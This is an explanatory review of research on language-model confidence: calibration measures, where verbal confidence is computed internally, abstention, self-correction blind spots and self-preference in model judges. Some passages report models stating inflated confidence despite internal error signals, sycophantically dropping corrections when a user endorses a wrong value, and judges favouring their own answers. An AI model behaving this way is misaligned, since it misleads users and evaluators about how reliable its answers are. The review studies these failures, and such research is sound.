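AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except one, where it has 94% and the wrong answer has 95%, so the AUROC is 24/25 = 0.96.

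The calibration is terrible, though. The average confidence is 94.5% and the accuracy is 50%, a gap of 44.5 points. Two other measures come up below. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and here it is 0.43. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across ranges of confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each range. All ten answers here fall in the range from 90% to 100%, so the ECE equals the overall gap, 0.445.

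Rescaling leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.96. But the average confidence is now 50%, the same as the accuracy, and the Brier score falls to 0.10. The five answers above 50% have an average confidence of 75%, and four of them are right.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 got 53% of 554 placements right in a task with images, while its token probabilities averaged 97%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities lowered the average to 53% but hardly changed the AUROC, which went from 0.644 to 0.623.

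Given some similar questions with known answers, bad calibration is fairly easy to fix without changing the model, by rescaling its stated confidence. Rescaling can't fix bad ranking, because if a model states the same confidence for right and wrong answers, they will still have the same confidence afterward.

### Where the number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might assess every answer automatically and look up the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

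The prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer and a final colon. The model then wrote its rating. Processing at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so processing at the line break couldn't use the rating instructions. If a usable assessment of the answer was already present at the line break, the model must have produced it without being asked.

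The researchers first steered the model using the difference between its average hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. They added this direction at one token and one layer at a time. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Adding it had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the token just before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first word.

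Activation patching gave the same order. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average of other answers, the model's confidence dropped to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence. Restoring the state at the colon brought back nearly all of the confidence, but only when done in later layers.

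The researchers swapped the line break's hidden states between questions to test whether they held a level of confidence or only the answer, from which later layers could work out a rating. Putting a state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect, so the state carries a level of confidence that still affects the rating when moved to a different question.

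Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt:

| What the researchers blocked | Share of ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| The colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, the same as for a control token |
| The line break reading the answer | About 20%, in layers 22 to 28 |
| The colon reading the line break | About 21%, in layers 30 to 36 |

The information therefore seems to go from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon. At the colon, the model doesn't need to attend to the question or the answer again.

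This can't be the only route, since about four-fifths of the ratings survived each block. In the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the tokens in between already carried the information. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant route in the settings they studied. They found the same storage position in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with most of their methods, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

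### What the stored signal contains

The stored signal contains more information than the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a separate and richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

Although the model's own ratings reflect more than token probability, they were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average token probability.

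A follow-up suggests what the extra ingredient might be. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For each kind of confidence, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for predicting the later decision − AUROC for predicting correctness

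Verbal confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The gap averaged +0.16 and was about as large in the four reasoning models as in the others. For token probability in the non-reasoning models, the gap was close to zero.

Such a gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence. Its confidence would then predict its decisions very well, even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). Kumaran interprets this remainder as a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence, but a random error affecting both the rating and the later decision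 would leave the same pattern.

Hidden states in Gemma 4 31B also support this. A probe applied just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, could predict whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

### Components that inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push the stated number up. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which first answered a factual question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the rating, the researchers measured

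preference for high numbers = average score of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − average score of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30

The researchers compared two prompts that were identical except that one contained the model's own wrong answer and the other contained the correct answer. For their search, they used the cases where the model was much more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

The preference came mostly from a few components in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, these were mainly MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35, with layer 30 contributing most. In Llama, a single attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect. Both models have hundreds of thousands of connections between components, but cutting the 3,000 most important ones removed 74% to 79% of the preference. At least 80% of the top ten components were the same across different sets of questions, so the inflation doesn't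 seem to depend much on the topic.

Intervening on the top ten components improved calibration on the PopQA question set. Steering these components cut Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111. In Llama, replacing their outputs with a fixed average cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

The Llama result may not mean much, even though it looks almost perfect. A model that is right 20% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 20% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. Llama's Brier score after the intervention was 0.161. Inserting the same average for every question could easily make a model's ratings more uniform, and neither measure shows that Llama got better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

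### Information that the stated number leaves out

Small models' stated confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones poorly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximal confidence on more than 90% of questions when simply asked for a percentage. Yet probes of their hidden states can separate right from wrong answers on the same questions with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

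Gemma 3 4B was nearly certain of 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. Probes of the model's internal activations reached 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token. These results don't show whether the model itself can use the information the probes found.

Cacioli then tried to train Gemma to state confidence that matched how often it was right. The model answered each of 2,000 questions ten times, and the share it got right set the confidence it was trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The first attempt, planned in advance, used only questions where the most common answer was right, so almost all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. When Cacioli added the remaining questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on questions not used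 in training. Shuffling the same targets among the questions gave 0.501, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the gain.

The repaired model is still badly calibrated. Its stated confidence is almost always either 5% or 95%, and the answers given those ratings are right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. It also answers fewer questions correctly than before (49.7%). Still, a single written number now separates right from wrong answers fairly well, so the original number was uninformative at least partly because the model had never learned to give an informative one.

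### Stated confidence in frontier models

Larger models use more of the scale, but they vary a lot. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, and others had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

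Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, which helps Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model. But a model with the same 82.7% accuracy that always stated 82.7% confidence would score 0.143. Gemini scored better than that, so its stated confidence must also have been somewhat higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Overconfidence is common, but Opus 4.6 was underconfident on every type of question.

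*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested newer models as financial analysts that had to find and combine facts from a folder of invented documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, but 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5's answers with confidence of at least 90 had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% were right. When irrelevant documents filled the folder, Fable 5 became overconfident by 4.6 points, while GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by 17.

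These figures come from only 41 questions, each asked three times. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. With all documents in the folder, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80, but provisional regrading lowered this share to about half.

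### Whether confidence affects what a model does

A model's stated confidence could be unreliable even if the model uses some internal confidence to decide what to do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models abstain.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. When given the same questions with a fifth option to abstain, it chose that option 56.6% of the time. The researchers rescaled the token probabilities from the first round to match the model's accuracy. These rescaled probabilities predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its first-round confidence was about 77%. That threshold is cautious, but it only raised accuracy to 69.1% on the questions the model still answered.

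To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the steering mainly changed whether the model answered.

The way the researchers found the steering direction weakens the conclusion somewhat. They contrasted questions by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. Because this measure includes confidence in abstaining, steering along the direction should affect abstention almost by construction. Kumaran's later steering experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this problem because its direction came from ratings that the model gave before abstaining was an option, and pushing towards low confidence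 still made the model abstain more. Confidence may also influence whether a model rethinks an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering confidence at a proposed answer changed how often reasoning models backtracked, and did so more reliably than rewording the text to sound more or less sure.

How readily a model abstains is partly a matter of policy. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced a test with 6,000 factual questions that also measures whether models recognise gaps in their knowledge. In the current results on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, with 8%. A model can keep this rate low by declining to answer, even if it knows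 very little. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more right and more wrong answers.

### Tasks that are too hard

Abstaining is harder to get right in reasoning tasks, where a model may have to attempt a problem before it can detect that it is stuck. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) used Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It failed, then stated that an expression equal to 0.6 was equal to 0.3.

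The researchers tested five other open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on puzzles with three to eight numbers. Without special instructions, the models almost never gave up, even where most of their answers were wrong. Telling them that they could give up helped some models but had no effect on GPT-OSS 120B. Among the hardest puzzles, Qwen3-32B with this instruction gave up on only about 30% of those it solved in no more than half of several tries, and on about 10% of those it solved more often.

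The usual reward in training explains why a model would keep going. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an attempt with probability p of success is worth p on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Even a hopeless guess costs nothing. Guan and colleagues changed the reward to +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt is then worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

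which is positive only if p is above one half. A model that never refuses can't discover that refusing pays, so they also turned failed attempts into examples of refusal. On their measure of how often a model that fails gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, Qwen3-8B went from 65.5% to 7.0%, and Qwen3-14B from 78.6% to 1.0%. Since a change of incentives had such a large effect, the original models' persistence was at least partly a habit from training.

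It is less clear whether models can tell in advance that a task is too hard. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Self-Awareness of Large Reasoning Models' Capability Boundaries*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of four open reasoning models at the last token of a maths or science question, before any reasoning began. The classifiers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether the model would solve the question. Yet when given questions they couldn't solve, the models often kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

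The choice of questions may explain most of this apparent self-knowledge. To make the difference clearer, Zhang and colleagues added grade-school word problems, which the models solved more than 90% of the time, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which they solved less than 10% of the time. A classifier that only identified which set a question came from would be right about nine times in ten. A more convincing test would use questions of similar style and difficulty.

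The same study has better evidence from the reasoning itself, though only for competition maths problems. The final answer was always wrong when the model's chain of thought contained more expressions of doubt than of confidence, and right 80% to 98% of the time when confidence dominated. The model has already tried the problem by then, so the doubt may reflect failed attempts rather than foresight, but the software could still use it to decide when to stop.

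### When a model's check of its own answer helps

Asking a model whether its answer is true takes an extra pass, so it is worth doing only if the reply adds information to the token probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, May 2026) compares these two signals in five small open models, using difficult school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

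| Model | Questions | Average token probability | Total token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| Phi-2 | Science | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Science | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Science | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
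| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Misconceptions | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | Misconceptions | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On the science questions, the check clearly helped three models, which got 49% to 60% of the questions right. The two it didn't help got only 28% right, hardly better than guessing among four options. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't judge answers to them either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B also had to answer without its usual chain of thought, so its result is weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use.

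The check was never the best signal on the misconception questions. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means it was more likely to approve its wrong answers than its right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. If a false belief produced the answer, the same belief is likely to lead the model to approve it. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess.

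Suppose a user will accept errors in at most 10% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. If the model used P(True) to choose which science questions to answer, it could answer 46% of them. With total token probability, which needs no extra pass, it could answer 33%. On the questions about misconceptions, P(True) would do worse despite the extra pass, letting the model answer 0.3% compared with 12% for total token probability.

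## Why models overlook their own mistakes

A model runs a check like P(True) only when prompted to. In ordinary use, it has to detect its mistakes without being asked, often in the middle of a reply. If it leaves a mistake uncorrected, either it couldn't recognise the mistake or it was able to but failed to do so unprompted.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separately tested whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them, which earlier work on self-correction had mostly tested together. They built a dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, of logical mistakes in solutions written by language models, and asked leading models of the time to find them. The models generally struggled, even when the mistakes were unambiguous. But when the researchers told a model where the mistake was and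 let it retry from that point, accuracy rose on all five of their reasoning tasks. They concluded that the models could fix mistakes but not find them.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still had trouble locating the error in a wrong solution to a maths problem, even when they were given a correct solution.

A model can correct an answer without finding the wrong step. It can solve the problem again, get a different result and give that instead. A test that scores only the final answer is therefore easier than one that requires the model to locate the mistake.

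### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model's response to a mistake depends on where the mistake appears. Each case consists of a question and a wrong answer. In one condition, the wrong answer is in the user's message, which the model replies to. In the other, the software puts the same words at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

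In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong answer is 3. The model replied that the answer is 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but it stopped writing without correcting the error when the 3 was in its own reply.

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

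Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 99.7% when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when the error was in its own. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 0.572, or about 57%. A blind spot of zero means the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative one means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

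The benchmark has three sets of questions. The table shows the average accuracy of 14 open models that either had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode switched off.

| Questions | Where the errors come from | Cases | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5: trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A | A simple rule, such as going one letter too far | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
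| GSM8K-SC: grade-school word problems | GPT-4.1 put a mistake into a correct solution | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| PRM800K-SC: harder maths problems | Models made them while solving the problems | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. It averaged 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most other commercial models don't let users write the start of a reply, so Tsui couldn't run the test on them.

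The models differed widely on the trivial questions. When the error was in the model's own turn, Llama 4 Scout answered correctly 97.6% of the time, while Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off did so 0.4% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter model can work out which letter comes after A, so missing knowledge can't explain Qwen3-32B's low score.

The blind spot also appeared on two tasks from BIG-Bench Mistake, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, where it averaged 62.8%. On the tracking task, Qwen3-14B scored 99.6% with the error in the user's message and 9.6% with the error in its own turn. So this newer model almost always recovered from mistakes in the user's message on a task where earlier models had struggled to find mistakes, though it may have done so by solving the task again.

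These results are strong evidence that models have an ability they don't use, but they don't show that models are lenient toward a mistake because they take it for their own. Besides the apparent author, the two conditions differ in what comes next, since the model has to begin a new reply after a user's message, while stopping is a natural continuation after a complete answer in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

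Other evidence suggests that models have no special ability to recognize their own writing. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), reasoning models detected changes to other models' chains of thought about as well as changes to their own.

A model may also fail to correct an error in the user's message when the user endorses it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would correct wrong values that the researchers had planted. One model corrected 11% of them unprompted, and the other corrected 41%. When a user endorsed the wrong value, both rates fell to about zero.

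### What models learn to do after a mistake

Models wrote far more correction words, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own turn. On the word problems, they wrote 179.5% more. Tsui looked for the cause in the data that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant.

In five datasets for training ordinary assistants, the typical example contained no correction words, and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other. Part of this difference must arise because reasoning models write much more. The count also includes "But" and "No", which often have nothing to do with a mistake. Still, the explanation is plausible because people who write or choose example answers prefer polished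 ones, so few examples show an assistant making a mistake and then correcting it in the same reply.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on average. But the blind spot is a ratio, so it would also shrink if the model got worse at correcting users' errors. The underlying accuracies show how much of the reduction comes from the model getting better at correcting its own.

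| Questions | Error in user's message, before and after | Error in model's turn, before and after | Blind spot, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7%, 67.8% | 13.6%, 61.9% | 82.9%, 8.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2%, 55.6% | 1.9%, 36.3% | 97.1%, 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1%, 29.5% | 2.0%, 23.2% | 88.9%, 21.2% |

The model became less accurate on users' errors in the first two sets. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the blind spot would have fallen to 22% and 44% instead of 9% and 35%, so about a sixth of the reduction on these sets is an artefact of the ratio. The rest occurred because the model became much more accurate on errors in its own turn. On the third set, it improved on both kinds of error.

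More than 98% of the training examples weren't about maths, yet the model improved on maths problems. This suggests that it learned a general habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematical knowledge. The examples differ from ordinary training data in ways other than the corrections, such as containing more reasoning. Tsui ran a control on a reduced version of the same data and concluded that the corrections account for a large share of the effect. The reduced version still contained some trial and error, because its solutions ruled out wrong options in multiple-choice questions.

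Reasoning models, which train on many such corrections, have little or no blind spot on average. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was slightly better at correcting errors in its own turn than users' errors on both maths sets. The 8-billion-parameter version still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions, so this training doesn't always remove the problem.

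The Qwen3 models give a particularly clear comparison because the same network can run with thinking on or off. When the errors were in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% over the three sets with thinking off and 89.4% with it on. The network must have the ability, but the model seldom uses it when thinking is off.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, studied where models get the habit of writing "wait". They examined 18 cases where developers or researchers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote the word. In 17 of them, the model still hardly ever wrote it afterwards, although accuracy on maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. But 13 of 14 such models picked up the habit after fine-tuning on written reasoning. This supports Tsui's view that the habit comes from training data. Since models can improve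 a great deal at maths without writing "wait", counting the word is a poor measure of how well a model reasons.

### Steering towards correction

Tsui also looked inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for what separates the two conditions. At the last token of the error, the text so far is the same except for the marker that shows who is speaking. The average difference between the hidden states at that token therefore gives a direction for the speaker's role:

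d = average of (h_model − h_user)

Here h_model is the hidden state when the error is in the model's turn, and h_user is the hidden state when the error is in the user's message. While the models processed an error in their own turn, Tsui subtracted this direction, multiplied by a strength α, from the hidden state. This should make the hidden state more like the one for a user's error.

On the word problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8% at strength α = 3 and to 31.4% at α = 5. Random directions of the same size gave 1.9% and 2.8%, and steering the opposite way gave almost zero. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8% at the higher strength. The direction clearly influences correction, but Llama and Qwen scored 65.2% and 89.5% when the error was in the user's message, so steering closed only about half of the gap in Llama and three-fifths in Qwen.

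The direction came from the word problems but also helped on the harder maths set. On the trivial questions, the results were mixed. Llama reached 48.6% at α = 3 but fell to 27.3% at α = 5, while Qwen did no better than with a random direction. At α = 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before it corrected the error, as though the text so far had come from a user. This is good evidence that the direction represents the speaker's role.

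### Adding the word "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn was much simpler and had a larger effect. When Tsui did this, the blind spot of the 14 models shrank by an average of 89.3%. Average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on the trivial questions, from 18.3% to 79.6% on the word problems and from 20.0% to 50.4% on the harder maths. "But" and "However" helped too, though less on the two maths sets. Since these words supply no information about the problem, the models must already have had most of what they needed to correct the errors.

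"Wait" seems to work largely independently of the role direction. Tsui found that the word shifted the hidden state along that direction by as much as steering at a strength of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, whereas steering had needed a strength of about 3. Tsui measured only one layer, so the word could still affect how the model represents the speaker in other layers. Tsui suggests that models learn in their first stage of training that reconsideration tends to follow words like "wait".

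Every answer in Self-Correction Bench is wrong, so the benchmark can't test whether "Wait" also makes models abandon correct answers. A model that changed every answer would score very well as long as its new answers were right.

Kou and colleagues tried to test this on OLMo-3 7B, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, by inserting either "Wait" or the neutral word "Next" after a correct step. According to a language model used as a judge, OLMo revised the correct step 15.3 percentage points more often after "Wait". An automatic search for changed numbers found no such difference. Neither measure was reliable. The judge caught only about a quarter of the revisions that human experts identified, and when another model checked a sample of the changes flagged by the search, it confirmed only one in ten. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

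*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) more directly estimates the harm of adding "Wait". Its experiments added the word whenever a response from a 9-billion-parameter model ended before 1,024 tokens or without a final answer, so it also followed many complete, short answers. For models that further training hadn't damaged, this lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with one exception that lost 9.3 points. The word must therefore have turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. The effect is small compared with the gains in Tsui's experiment, but every answer there needed correcting.

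### What it means when a model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models write "wait" without intervention, but the word doesn't always mark a mistake. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 stretches of reasoning with and without a planted arithmetic error and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so in 47.1% of cases with an error and 19.9% of cases without one. After this training, the figures rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. The trained model is better at responding to errors but also raises more false alarms.

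If one in ten stretches of reasoning contained an error, these rates would produce a "wait" after an error in 0.1 × 0.737 = 7.4% of all stretches, and a "wait" after correct reasoning in 0.9 × 0.254 = 22.9%. Only about a quarter of the "wait"s would follow an error.

Studies of ordinary reasoning also find that most reconsideration changes nothing. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes cases where the word "wait" leads a model to rethink its approach from cases where the model is double-checking a solution it has already reached. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after they first reached an answer. More than 90% of their reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually less than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The correction rate is low partly because a right first answer needs no correction, but the confirmations also include repeated wrong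 answers.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Planted errors are useful for testing whether a model uses an ability it has, because they can be placed in problems the model can solve. A model's own mistakes, however, tend to occur on problems it finds hard, where it may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

Tsui showed three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in a user's message, mistakes that each had made and left uncorrected. The models got only 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases right, depending on the model and the set of questions. Some of the maths problems were at olympiad level, but leaving out the hardest ones raised the figures for one set only from 6–10% to 10–13%.

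These percentages are a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models could have caught, because a model might have corrected some of the others in a different setting. But some of the successful corrections may be luck, since a new attempt at a problem can succeed where the first one failed. Ruling this out would require comparing their success rate with that of fresh attempts at the same problems, without the wrong solution in the prompt.

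Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65.2% of the planted errors in word problems when the errors appeared in the user's message, but only 9.9% of its own mistakes in one collection of maths problems. Tsui therefore warns that the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often models overlook mistakes in real use. Even if the blind spot were removed completely, small models might still leave most of their mistakes on hard problems uncorrected.

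Reasoning models show a similar contrast. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning chains of four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school problems, the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output reached a wrong conclusion in their chain but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected errors in 43% of cases on the grade-school problems and 82% on harder ones.

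Phan and colleagues then looked at chains without planted errors. At most 1.9% of these chains were wrong but were followed by a right answer, a low figure partly because most of the chains were right. When the chain was wrong, the models recovered in up to 11% of cases, still far below the rate for planted errors.

The researchers conclude that natural mistakes rarely activate the mechanism that corrects planted ones. A simpler explanation is that the models could solve nearly all of the problems used for the planted errors, whereas their natural mistakes occur mostly in the few problems they couldn't solve. Planting errors only in problems that a model usually gets wrong would help distinguish between these explanations.

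### An internal signal that doesn't repair the answer

If a model's hidden states contain information about a mistake, that information might help to correct the mistake. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an answer was wrong, using the model's hidden state at the end of the solution. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems. Yet the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

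Yuan and colleagues describe this as awareness that the model conceals, but the probe may mostly be detecting which problems are hard. A probe that could tell right solutions from wrong ones to the same problem would be useful for choosing among several attempts. With 12 attempts per problem, the probe's choices were right 62% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did slightly worse than a random choice. Wrong solutions still got somewhat higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, so the probe isn't detecting difficulty alone.

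In the most informative test, which didn't depend on the probe, the researchers used the correct answers to identify every wrong solution and asked the model to revise only those. Accuracy rose from 60% to 61% for the smaller model and from 70% to 71% for the larger one, so even perfect error detection hardly helped these models. Telling a model that a solution is wrong helps less than telling it where the solution goes wrong, as Tyen and colleagues did.

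### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often use language models to judge other models' work, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Many studies have found that these judges favour their own answers, a tendency called self-preference. It resembles the blind spot, since in both cases a model accepts its own mistakes. But a judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better.

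To separate bias from real quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a more trustworthy reference score from the score a judge gives its own answer. If the judge gives its answer 8 out of 10 and the reference score is 7, only the extra point counts as possible bias.

A second problem remains. If a judge got a question wrong, it will probably also be bad at judging other answers to that question. It might choose its own wrong answer out of confusion, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model, while keeping the question and the better alternative the same. They then calculated

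self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

The table shows two of their results on the MMLU exam questions.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |

Both judges would seem to favour themselves without the control, which removes the effect for Llama but not for Qwen. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after the control was applied, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent favouritism therefore came from judges failing to recognise wrong answers from any source.

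On MMLU, the remaining self-preference grew steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The largest model's result rests on only 50 wrong answers, but the trend agrees with earlier findings that larger models show more self-preference. Asking judges to reason before choosing didn't consistently help. Judges may also favour other models from their own family, as some studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found.

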